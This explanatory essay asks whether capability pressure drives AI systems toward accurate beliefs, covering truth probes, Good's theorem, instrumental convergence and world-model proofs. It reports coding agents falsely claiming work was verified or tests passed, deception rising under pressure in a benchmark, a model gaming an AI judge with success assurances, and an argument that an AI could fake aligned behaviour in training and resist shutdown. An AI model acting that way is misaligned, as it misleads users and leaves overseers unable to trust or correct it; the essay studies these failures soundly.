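# Whether capability pressure pushes AI systems toward accurate beliefs

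## What it means for an AI system to believe something

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Most current AI systems are built around one, including agents that write software and operate other programs with little supervision. Developers build these systems under capability pressure, which is whatever in training, selection or competition favours systems that perform better on tasks. Philosophers and AI safety researchers disagree about whether this pressure pushes the systems toward accurate beliefs, or leaves some errors in place and even creates new ones. The dispute affects how far people can rely on what AI systems tell them. It also rests on the assumption that these systems have beliefs and that someone can find out what they are.

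Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent reports that the bug is fixed and that all tests pass, but two tests fail. Tests are small programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should. The agent may have registered the two failures and written the opposite, which would be a lie or something close to one. It may have misread the long test output and registered that every test passed. Or nothing inside it may have tracked the result, and it wrote "all tests pass" because reports of finished work tend to end that way.

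The fact (two tests fail) and the report (what the system says is true) are the same in each case, but the belief differs. From here on, "belief" means an internal state that represents something as true and guides the system's reasoning and action. This use of the word doesn't imply that the system is conscious.

AI systems sometimes report work as done or verified when it was not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a session in which the model edited a workflow for revenue reports, made several checks without running it, and told the user that the change was "verified end-to-end". The workflow failed as soon as the user ran it. Anthropic found false reports of this kind in 16 of 886 sampled everyday uses. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used a broader definition, counting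 any claim that went beyond the agent's own records, and found at least one such claim in 37% of 435 reports.

The records seldom show which of the three explanations is right. In the study by Yang and colleagues, one agent reported "All clean" after filtering a checking tool's output down to a line saying that 236 files had been checked and no fixes applied. The tool can print that line even when it has found errors, so a misreading would explain the report. Other cases are less clear. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,118 episodes in which developers pushed back against an agent, and about 23% of them involved inaccurate reports by the agent on its own work. "Cannot determine" made up 48% of the causes assigned to those reports. Asking the agent afterwards is of limited help, because its explanation is another report that may also be inaccurate.

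*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for deception designed to exclude honest error. It gave the agent the relevant fact, for instance a tool message stating that a file does not exist, and checked whether the agent still claimed to have downloaded it. Each task had a neutral version and one that added pressure, a reward, an opportunity to deceive or a conflict of aims. On tasks that required tools, OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Sol gave deceptive accounts in 2.2% of the neutral versions and 36.8% of the others. The facts and tools were identical in both, so ignorance cannot explain the rise. Indifference to the truth still could, because a system that writes whatever the situation seems to call for would also respond to pressure.

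### Asking, watching and looking inside

The simplest way to find out what a model believes is to ask it. A single answer is weak evidence, since a model told to speak as Darwin in 1882 will deny knowing about DNA, so researchers standardise the conditions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as what its ordinary assistant persona says consistently when it has no incentive to lie, and checks this by sampling five answers to each question. The procedure then discards every question the assistant answers wrongly. That suits a study of whether a detector can recover knowledge that a model contradicts in role-play, but it prevents the procedure from identifying false beliefs. A more basic problem with asking is that if a model contradicts itself across conversations, its assertions alone do not show which of them, if either, it believes.

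A system's actions give more evidence of its beliefs than its statements alone. A person who says it will stay dry and then packs an umbrella has given some evidence that she doesn't believe what she said. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a triad of beliefs, desires and actions in which knowing two often lets an observer predict the third. An animal's desires are fairly plain (food, safety, mates), so its behaviour reveals its beliefs. It is unclear what drives language models have, if any, so both their desires and their beliefs are unknown. Their beliefs also change with context far more than an animal's do.

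Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the behavioural idea into a measurement. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case they put 16 different questions to the model. Some asked how probable the unknown fact was, and others asked for a decision that depended on it, such as whether to test the patient or take a bet at stated odds. They then supposed that one number *z* between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision *j* the assumed relation was

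logit Pr(yes to *j* | *z*) = α<sub>j</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> · logit(*z*), with β<sub>j</sub> > 0,

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). In words, the stronger the belief, the likelier the "yes", and each question may have its own threshold. The test was whether a value of *z* inferred from some of the answers would predict the others.

For highly capable models, the inferred belief ranked the model's answers to two cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models scored much lower. They also showed framing effects, often requiring a higher probability before acting when the same choice was presented as a bet. In the best models, the answer to one plain request for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of answers. Smolin and Wilder also let models reason aloud several times about the same case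 and found that about half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model happened to follow. A belief can therefore belong to one session rather than to the model as such, as a belief about tests that ran five minutes ago surely does.

These results show that capable models behave as though they had stable degrees of belief, but the method was not meant to measure whether those beliefs are accurate. It also would not detect a model that lied consistently across all 16 questions, because the lies would fit the equation just as well as sincere answers.

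### Truth probes

Researchers can also bypass behaviour and read a model's internal activity. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers turns every word into a long list of numbers, called activations. A truth probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers and estimates whether the model represents the sentence as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, built theirs from 800 true and 800 false statements. They fed each statement to the model and recorded the activations **h** at its last word in a chosen layer. They then fitted a list of weights **w** and a constant *b* so that the score

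σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

came out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. Here **w** · **h** multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically, **w** is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far along it a statement lies. Once fitted, it can score statements it has never met.

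The direction a probe finds may not represent truth. The fitting procedure rewards anything that separates the true statements from the false ones, and truth is seldom the only difference between them. Training a system to predict text should lead it to represent how likely a sentence is to be written, and "Paris is in France" is both truer and far more commonly written than "Paris is in Peru". A probe that detected plausibility would therefore pass the same test as one that detected belief. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may track likelihood or coherence, but point out that such probes generalize well to other kinds of statement.

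In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein describe taking an earlier probe that had scored over 80% on common facts and adding negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about chance, even after they trained the probe on some negated sentences. Negations are easy to add to a dataset, but other confounds are harder to remove, because the statements used to fit a probe have to be settled and uncontroversial, and such statements also tend to be widely believed and easy to verify online.

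Some researchers have tried to find a model's beliefs without using statements labeled true or false. They look for a direction in the model's activations that only has to be consistent, so that the probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one. Herrmann and Levinstein object that too many things meet this condition or come close, including what most Westerners believe and what is true in some imaginary world.

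The evidence on how well probes generalise is mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that capable models, unlike weaker ones, have a consistent truth direction, and that probes fitted on simple statements also work on logical compounds and short question-answering. But it concedes that probes likely capture the overlap between fact and widely accepted human belief. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites work in which truth signals generalised poorly across datasets, and warns that a probe can learn its task without revealing what the model encodes. The coding agent is a hard case under either paper's findings, because "All tests pass" often appears at the end of a work report, and a probe that tracked plausibility would score it as true whatever the agent had registered about the two failures.

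### Whether language models have beliefs at all

Since no single kind of evidence is enough, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy.** The representation should be mostly right on subjects where the model ought to know the answer, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well.
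- **Coherence.** It should respect logic and survive rewording. A model that represents "all tests pass" as true should represent "at least one test fails" as false.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of decoding should work for cities, numbers and test results alike. Herrmann and Levinstein count this partly as a demand for usefulness to the researcher, and they report some weak evidence against it: the truth direction for affirmative sentences about cities differs from the one for negative sentences.
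- **Use.** The model should draw on the representation in deciding what to output. Researchers can check this by altering the activations. If pushing "umbrellas keep people dry" toward falsity makes a model recommend a newspaper for the rain, the representation was doing the work of a belief.

If the accuracy standard counts a state as a belief only when it is mostly correct, then the finding that models have mostly correct beliefs is partly true by definition. Herrmann and Levinstein reduce this problem by requiring accuracy only on well-settled matters. Researchers can use those matters to locate the representation, then look for systematic errors on other subjects. The informative evidence must therefore come from subjects where nobody used the model's correctness to decide what its beliefs were.

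A less demanding view is the intentional stance, which Smith and colleagues take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts what it does. No particular internal state is required. This leaves some indeterminacy about what a system believes. Someone who has left a keycard at home might be described as believing that it is on the bed, in the bedroom, or in a coat pocket, and if all these attributions predict the same behaviour, there may be no further fact about which is correct.

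Some critics deny that language models have beliefs in any sense. Murray Shanahan has argued that a bare language model does not really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein, who quote him, reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans came to track the truth about many things, and a text predictor might do so too. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys the main philosophical theories of belief, from those that identify belief with dispositions to behave to those that require internal representations, and concludes that agents built on language models can have beliefs under almost all of them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) is more cautious and notes that no theory of belief is generally accepted.

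The earlier definition of belief, as a state that both represents and guides, is stricter than the intentional stance because it requires something inside the system. Under this definition, behaviour is evidence of belief but does not constitute it. A model can therefore behave just as if it believed something it does not, and lying would be impossible otherwise. This is also why careful studies combine methods. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model uses a claim in related tasks, defends it under challenge and represents it internally as it does genuine knowledge.

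### What each stage of training rewards

Training never rewards a belief directly. It rewards outputs, and any effect on belief comes by way of them.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers show the model a vast amount of text and adjust it after each guess so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually followed. The usual penalty for a guess is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that word. Suppose writers complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" nine times in ten and with "Sydney" once. The average penalty is lowest when the model assigns 0.9 to "Canberra" and 0.1 to "Sydney". Pretraining thus rewards calibration, a match between probabilities and actual frequencies, but the frequencies are those of words in the text. It therefore pushes the model to reproduce the error as often as writers make it.

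Still, text is full of events, actions and their consequences, and predicting it well may require knowing something about them. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) suggests that next-word prediction may teach a system a world model in this way. A world model is the information that lets a system predict what its environment will do, including the effects of the system's own actions. It only has to capture what is useful for prediction and decision.

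In preference training, which comes next, the model produces several answers to the same request, people rate them, and developers adjust the model toward the higher-rated answers, usually with a second model that has learned to imitate the raters. This rewards answers that raters approve of, so answers that look true to someone without the time to check do well, whether or not they are true. Herrmann and Levinstein say these methods make models better at telling users what they want to hear.

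Verifiable-reward training replaces the rater with a program. The model attempts a mathematical problem or a piece of code, and the program sets the reward by checking the answer or running tests. A false belief about the code can lower the reward, because broken code fails the tests. But the program usually does not check what the model reports about its work. Tang and colleagues found that false self-reports made up a growing share of agents' failures even as the overall failure rate fell. They suggest that current rewards may favour correct code and claims of completion, while honest reporting remains harder to measure.

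When another AI model does the judging, the problem can affect predictions as well as reports. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a system trained to predict what software tools will return. It learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, and the judge's scores rose although the predictions did not become more accurate.

### The competing views

One view holds that accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, so AI systems' beliefs will become more accurate as the systems grow more capable. For example, a coding agent that has to deliver working programs must register somewhere whether its tests passed.

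A rival view is that training corrects only the beliefs it tests, so an error can survive any increase in capability if no result ever counts against it.

Others hold that training can cause distortions, which are systematic errors in belief that training or selection favours, rather than random errors or ignorance. For example, an agent that earns more by sounding sure of its work might come to believe the work is better than it is.

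## The argument that accurate beliefs serve almost any goal

When an agent chooses an action, the result usually depends on facts the agent is unsure of. The argument that capable systems will converge on true beliefs rests partly on a theorem about what the agent gains by learning those facts.

### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why a bettor should prefer a probability based on more evidence. A horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and much else about the race, yet each may be correct relative to its own evidence. The statistician I. J. Good replied ten years later that a bettor with more evidence can expect to choose better. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts how Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage had each reached a similar result before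 Good.

Good proved that an agent never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation before it chooses. An outcome's utility is a number that represents how much the agent values it, and an act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the utility of act *a* when the world is in state *s*, and let *e* stand for a possible result of the observation. An agent that doesn't look has to pick one act to cover every case, and the best it can expect is

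max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*s*</sub> P(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*e*</sub> Σ<sub>*s*</sub> P(*s*, *e*) *u*(*a*, *s*).

The right-hand side only splits the probability of each state according to the result that would accompany it. An agent that looks can pick a different act for each result, so it expects

Σ<sub>*e*</sub> max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*s*</sub> P(*s*, *e*) *u*(*a*, *s*).

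Let *a*₀ be the act the agent would have chosen without looking. Whatever the result, *a*₀ is still available, so the best act for that result does at least as well as *a*₀. Adding up over all the results gives the theorem. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares the agent who looks to a government that wants to maximise national income and may set a different tax regime in each state. That government can't do worse than one that must impose a single regime on the whole country, because it could always choose the same regime everywhere.

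Suppose the coding agent can submit its bug fix, which is worth 10 if the fix works and −10 if it doesn't, or hold the fix back, which is worth 0. It estimates a 0.4 chance that the fix works. Without a test, submitting has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, so its better option is to hold the fix back, for 0. Now add a free test that gives the right verdict 80% of the time. The chance that the fix works and passes is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the chance that it is broken and passes anyway is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If the agent submits only after a pass, its expected utility is 0.32 × 10 − 0.12 × 10 = 2.

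The test helps only when its result changes what the agent does. A test that was right only 60% of the time would be worth nothing here, because even a pass would raise the chance that the fix works to only 50%, and submitting would be no better than holding back.

The agent also expects the test to make its beliefs more accurate. Before the test, it expects to assign the true answer a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52 on average. The test raises this to about 0.69, and no free observation can lower this expected probability for an agent that updates correctly.

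However, all these calculations use the agent's own probabilities. As Ahmed and Salow note, a tip can mislead, and the theorem shows only that listening is better in expectation. If the test were in fact wrong 80% of the time and the agent still trusted it, submitting after a pass would earn an average of 0.08 × 10 − 0.48 × 10 = −4. The theorem therefore explains why an agent that already knows how far to trust its evidence should want more of it, but not how the agent came to know that.

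### What the theorem assumes

Information is "free" only if getting it uses no resources, including time, and means giving up no other opportunities. Real agents need computation, memory and time to learn things, so they can rationally leave many facts unlearned.

The agent must also know beforehand that it will update correctly and then pick the best act. Suppose the coding agent registers every failed test as a pass. It then submits every time, and its expected payoff is −2, whereas never testing would have given it 0. Ahmed and Salow cite work by John Geanakoplos that traces failures of the theorem to faults of this kind, including wishful thinking and forgetfulness. The theorem assumes that agents handle evidence well, so it can't be used to show that they will. It does show that picking the best act for each result is at least as good as any other rule for turning results into acts,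 so an agent that could choose how to update would have reason to update correctly.

Ahmed and Salow argue that even a perfect updater can lose by looking if its perception is inexact. Imagine a clock with no markings and a single hand, which points in one of 60 directions. A glance narrows the hand's position to the true one and its two neighbours. If the true position is odd, two of the three candidates are even, and if it is even, two are odd. If bets on "odd" and "even" each cost 60 cents and pay a dollar for a win, an agent that has glanced will always buy the losing one. The case depends on the agent not knowing exactly what its evidence is, because otherwise it could infer that the hand points to the middle candidate. Ahmed and Salow accept that it is disputed whether perception ever works like this.

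The argument also assumes that nobody else reacts to what the agent knows, since in some games a player does worse because others expect it to be informed. It further assumes that the agent does not care about the belief itself. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She prefers the novel for its suspense, which a free plot summary naming the villain would spoil.

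Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the total evidence theorem to agents that learn from uncertain evidence. But Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, showed that it does not hold for agents whose beliefs are too imprecise to express as single probabilities, at least under the plausible existing decision theories for such agents.

### Why agents might seek better beliefs

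Good's agent accepts information it is offered. Some writers on AI expect capable systems to also seek out better information and better ways of thinking on their own.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) argued that accurate beliefs serve any system that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, even a robot that only plays chess. Such a system has a strong reason to improve itself, because learning more efficiently would improve its performance from then on. To improve itself safely, it must understand how it works, so it has a reason to model itself accurately too.

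Omohundro also argued that irrational agents are open to exploitation. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for one that returns a dollar if it doesn't. If it buys both, it spends $1.20 and is certain to get back $1. Rivals profit from finding such flaws, so markets and natural selection tend to remove them, but only those someone is currently exploiting. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to look for every possible vulnerability in itself and remove it, unless doing so took too many resources.

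The betting argument supports coherence, but coherent beliefs can still be inaccurate. An agent that gives rain a probability of 0.9 and no rain 0.1 is coherent, and no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from it. If it rains on one day in ten, the agent still loses an average of 80 cents on every 90-cent ticket it buys that pays $1 for rain. Repeated losses correct that belief, provided that the agent bets and keeps track of the results.

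In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) called the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples include better cognition, self-preservation and acquiring resources. An AI whose only final goal was to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay would not value knowledge for its own sake, but it would need to know where the beaches end and whether its instruments miscount.

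Bostrom heavily qualified the claim about cognition. An agent that doesn't expect to meet bookmakers who could exploit its incoherent beliefs loses little by holding some, and may save effort by keeping them. An agent with access to reliable experts may have little need for knowledge of its own. He also gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. The thesis is also partly a matter of definition. By "intelligence" Bostrom means something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a more intelligent system will more or less automatically predict better. The definition doesn't settle whether it predicts better about everything, and he allows that even a superintelligent agent might fall short of full rationality in some domains.

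Others doubt that AI systems would have a motive to improve themselves. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that the incentives are more complicated than in the classic accounts of AI risk. Omohundro had already noted one complication, that a system that modifies itself might subtly change its own goals. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study an agent with randomly selected desires, and concluded that the odds that it would choose to enhance its own cognition are no better than even. The natural objection is that a model of one-off choices leaves out steps that put an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later, which are the steps that instrumental convergence is about.

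The case for information is stronger than the case for most other items on Bostrom's list. Good's theorem covers the relevant situation, in which an agent observes something now and makes a choice later, and it holds for any utility function that meets its assumptions. But it establishes only that free information does no harm. For any particular goal, most facts are worth nothing because they change no decision, so an agent that counts sand has no reason to get the dates of medieval treaties right. The argument predicts accuracy about facts relevant to the agent's choices, and the range of those facts depends on how varied the choices are.

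### The claim that reality "hits back"

These arguments rely on an agent that can see the benefit of better beliefs, but a language model in training doesn't weigh that benefit. In his essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives an argument that doesn't require it to: "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." This happens through the loss function, the formula that sets the penalty in training. A false belief leads to bad predictions, and training changes the model to reduce the penalty. A faulty way of forming beliefs also leads to bad predictions, so training corrects that too, and the correction fits in easily with the rest of the model's predictive machinery.

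Yudkowsky's purpose was to contrast beliefs with goals. Questions about the world have something close to a single set of right answers, and training pushes very different systems toward it, but there is no such set for goals. Suppose an AI has come to want as many digits of pi as possible, while its developers want it to make diamonds. If it works out that making diamonds during training is the best way to get its digits later, it will make diamonds, and no penalty will distinguish it from an AI that really wants them. Its beliefs about the world, including those about its developers, can all be true. Yudkowsky points to human evolution as the one precedent. Natural selection optimised people strictly for passing on their genes, and they became able to reach the Moon, but they also invented contraception, which works against passing on their genes.

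According to a supporting argument, the correction should spread beyond the subjects that training covers. Developers who want a system to understand the economy try to give it a general ability to draw inferences and learn from data, rather than a list of economic facts to recite, and it uses the same ability in astrophysics and psychology. A defect in that ability that causes errors in one field is therefore likely to cause errors in others. For example, a system that ignores how common a disease is when it interprets a medical test will probably also ignore how common a fault is when it debugs a program. Training that corrects the error in debugging would then also improve how the system interprets medical tests.

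Yudkowsky says that trying to preserve an exception is like training a system that understands arithmetic to answer that 222 + 222 = 555. The system may comply on its training problems, but the exception is likely to fail on new ones. He uses the comparison to argue that an AI will not reliably accept being shut down, but it applies even more directly to false beliefs.

The argument is strongest for general methods of reasoning. A wrong date for a treaty affects little else, so the need to perform well on other tasks does little to correct it. The difficult cases are errors that are systematic but confined to one subject, such as the quality of the system's own work. Whether competence on other tasks would remove such an error depends on whether the system judges its own work with the same mechanisms it uses for everything else.

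### The loss-function reply

Critics object that reality never acts on a learning system directly. In the simplest form of training, each step changes the model's parameters *θ* by the rule

*θ* ← *θ* − *η* ∇*L*(*θ*),

where *L* is the loss, ∇*L* is the direction in which it rises fastest, and *η* sets the size of the step. Facts about the world affect the model only so far as they affect *L*. Someone who can't feel pain will get a worse burn from a hot stove than other people, but the burn won't teach them to pull their hand away.

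A loss function can also penalise true answers. Suppose that people rating medical advice give a true answer an average score of 0.3 and a popular falsehood 0.7. If the model gives the true answer with probability *p* and the falsehood otherwise, its expected score is 0.3*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*) = 0.7 − 0.4*p*, which is highest when *p* is zero. A more capable learner would only reach the falsehood sooner. Yudkowsky himself says that human raters make systematic, predictable errors, and that the best explanation of their answers is one that predicts those errors.

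The reply also weakens his contrast between beliefs and goals. If developers reward good conduct in half of all training examples, training penalizes a tendency to misbehave as much as it penalizes ignorance. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* discusses whether MIRI researchers should think alignment is easier than they once did, given that the language model GPT-4 seems to follow directions and respect moral constraints fairly well. Yudkowsky answers that a goal can fit the loss on every tested case and still be wrong elsewhere, but so can a belief. The only contrast left is the claim that good reasoning, unlike good goals, spreads from tested subjects to untested ones.

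Defenders of convergence have two good responses. First, developers choose loss functions while competing to build systems that work, and a company that penalised true answers across the board would end up with a useless product. Second, a model can learn something true from biased raters. In the medical example, the belief that raters prefer this answer is true and useful. The model may also hold an accurate view of the medicine, in which case training has distorted what it reports without changing what it believes about the medicine.

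Defenders have to show that accuracy on a given subject affects something that training measures, or that the system reasons about that subject the same way it reasons about subjects where accuracy does. Formal results on world models are a partial attempt at this, limited to agents that succeed at a wide enough range of tasks. Defenders also have to show that training corrects what the system believes, not just what it reports. Critics need cases where real training systematically rewards falsehood, not just an argument that a loss function could. In those cases, the error has to enter the state that guides the system's actions and persist as the system becomes more capable, even though acting on it hurts performance elsewhere.

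## Proofs that capable agents must encode a model of their environment

Arguments about training give reasons to expect capable systems to develop accurate beliefs, but they don't rule out a system becoming capable without them. Several theorems are meant to settle whether this is possible. They assume an agent that already succeeds at some range of tasks, however it was trained, and derive what information its choices must contain.

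### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, studied regulators, devices that respond to changes in a system to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. They concluded that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. They added that a living brain, so far as it regulates successfully for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

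The proof establishes much less than this. It defines the best regulator as one that minimizes the entropy of the outcome, meaning how unpredictable the outcome is. Suppose a regulator sometimes gives different responses to the same state of the system. If those responses lead to different outcomes, the regulator could do better by sticking to one of them. If they lead to the same outcome, the variation is needless complexity. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always responds to the same state in the same way. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* explains that "model" in the proof means only that the response is a function of the system's state. A function can give the same response to every state, and a regulator like that needs no information about the system.

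Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the proof covers only good regulators without needless complexity. They proved a version that covers every good regulator, but it relies on an observer's interpretation. The observer picks a set of acceptable combinations of agent state and environment state that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. Whenever the agent is in internal state *x*, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that the set pairs with *x*. These beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and senses, and they are automatically true because the actual state of the environment is always among those the set allows.

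By this standard, even a doorstop has a model. It has only one internal state, so it always has the same belief, that the door is in an acceptable position. Virgo and colleagues accept that this model is trivial, and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose internal state changes with every clue. A theorem can support the convergence view only if it starts from an ability that a doorstop lacks.

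### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) starts from an agent that can achieve many different goals. The paper responds to an old dispute in robotics, in which Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour could come from sensing and reacting alone.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the environment moves to state *s*′ with a fixed probability, called the transition probability. A world model here is any estimate of these probabilities with bounded error. The agent sees the current state exactly, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. This rules out irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

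A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, and its depth *n* is the number of subgoals. A goal may also offer alternatives, as in Richens and colleagues' example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer. An agent with failure rate *δ* must, on every goal of depth up to *n*, have a chance of success at least 1 − *δ* times the highest chance achievable. Suppose the robot's repair would succeed 50% of the time and its search for an engineer 80%. If *δ* is 0.1, the robot must succeed at least 72% of the time, so it has to look for an engineer.

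An observer can learn from the robot's choice which alternative has the better chance, and the proof uses such choices as a measurement. Suppose a flaky test, one that gives different results on the same code, fails 30% of the time, and the observer wants to estimate that rate. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can press the left button and then get at most *r* failures in 24 runs of the test, or press the right button and then get more than *r*. The agent can't influence the test, so it should press the button for the likelier result. When *r* is 6, "more than 6" has a probability of 0.61, so the right button is better. When *r* is 7, "at most 7" has a probability of 0.56, so the left button is better. An optimal agent therefore switches at 7, and the observer estimates the failure rate at 7/24, or about 0.29. The observer gets this estimate without anyone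 running the test, just by seeing which button the agent presses for each *r*.

A less competent agent may switch too early or too late. If *δ* is 0.5, it may press the worse button whenever that button's result is at least half as likely as the other's. It could then switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives estimates from 0.25 to 0.33.

Theorem 1 covers the general case. If *p* is a transition probability and *p̂* is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

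|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

Each trial takes two subgoals, one for taking the action in the right state and one for the result, and the opening choice takes one more, so a goal of depth 50 allows 24 trials. With *n* = 50 and *δ* = 0.1, the bound places an event of probability 0.5 within about 0.11 of its true value. For an event of probability 0.01, the possible error is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent may treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. For the bound to place that event within a tenth of its true value, goals would have to be about 22,000 subgoals deep. Developers want an agent to know if a bug fix corrupts data one time in a hundred, but competence at tasks of moderate length doesn't guarantee that it does.

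The bound is less sensitive to failure. For an agent with *δ* = 0.9, which need only succeed a tenth as often as the best agent, goals must be nine times as deep to give the same precision. Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent trained to generalise to long tasks must have learned a world model.

Their Theorem 2 shows why the length of the tasks matters. If an agent is optimal for every goal it must reach immediately after its first action, its choices don't narrow the possible values of any single transition probability. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. If every action has the same effects, any choice is optimal, whether the chance of success is 1% or 99%. Its choices can show that one action is at least as likely to work as another, but either probability, taken alone, could still have any value. The theorem covers agents that only choose actions,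 so it doesn't apply to language model pretraining, which penalizes errors in the probabilities the model assigns to the next word.

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, then used a simplified version of the procedure to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with the least training to 0.034 for those with the most. Every group of agents failed completely at some goals, so Theorem 1 gave no guarantee for them, because its bound divides by zero at *δ* = 1. The estimates were still fairly accurate on average.

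Deeper goals hardly reduced the error for the least trained agents, which still averaged 0.155 at depth 600, probably because the procedure had already recovered what those agents had learned and the remaining error came from the agents themselves. All the agents planned with an explicit model built from their exploration, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent that has one, but it doesn't test whether agents designed without a model acquire one.

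### Changed environments

Theorem 1 assumes that the environment stays the same. In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that agents able to cope with changes in their environment must have learned what causes what.

Suppose a program decides whether to treat patients for a disease, and treatment is worthwhile if the chance of disease is above 30%. Half of the patients have a fever. Of those, 90% have the disease, compared with 10% of the rest. These figures are consistent with the disease causing the fever or the fever causing the disease. Now suppose every patient takes a drug that removes fever. If the disease causes the fever, half of the patients are still ill and the program should treat everyone. If the fever causes the disease, only 10% are ill and it should treat no one. The program can't determine which is right from the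 correlation alone.

Richens and Everitt consider changes that fix or shift one variable without regard to the others, as the drug does, and random mixtures of such changes. If the agent knows which change has occurred and always chooses optimally, its choices determine the whole causal structure, with all its probabilities, for every variable that affects its utility. *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that the agent must know how the immediate causes of its success work, then the causes of those causes, and so on. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion, and weak causal links may be missing from it. The result holds for almost all decision problems, except finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes how widely an outcome varies but never its average.

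This proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as diagnoses. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose decisions do affect it, such as a coding agent, which changes its environment with every edit.

Coping with a changed environment takes more knowledge than achieving new goals in a fixed one. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can plan perfectly without knowing whether a disease causes a fever or the fever causes the disease, as long as it can predict the whole next state, including both. A system could therefore perform well on every task developers set it and still have false causal beliefs that matter only when conditions change.

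### Randomness and hidden states

Theorem 1 also assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

An agent whose choices are partly random must still encode the transition probabilities as long as *δ* is below 0.5. At 0.5, it could choose between the alternatives by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing about those probabilities. The guarantee is weaker than before. With *δ* = 0.1 and 24 trials, the estimate for an event of probability 0.5 could be off by about 0.19 instead of 0.11.

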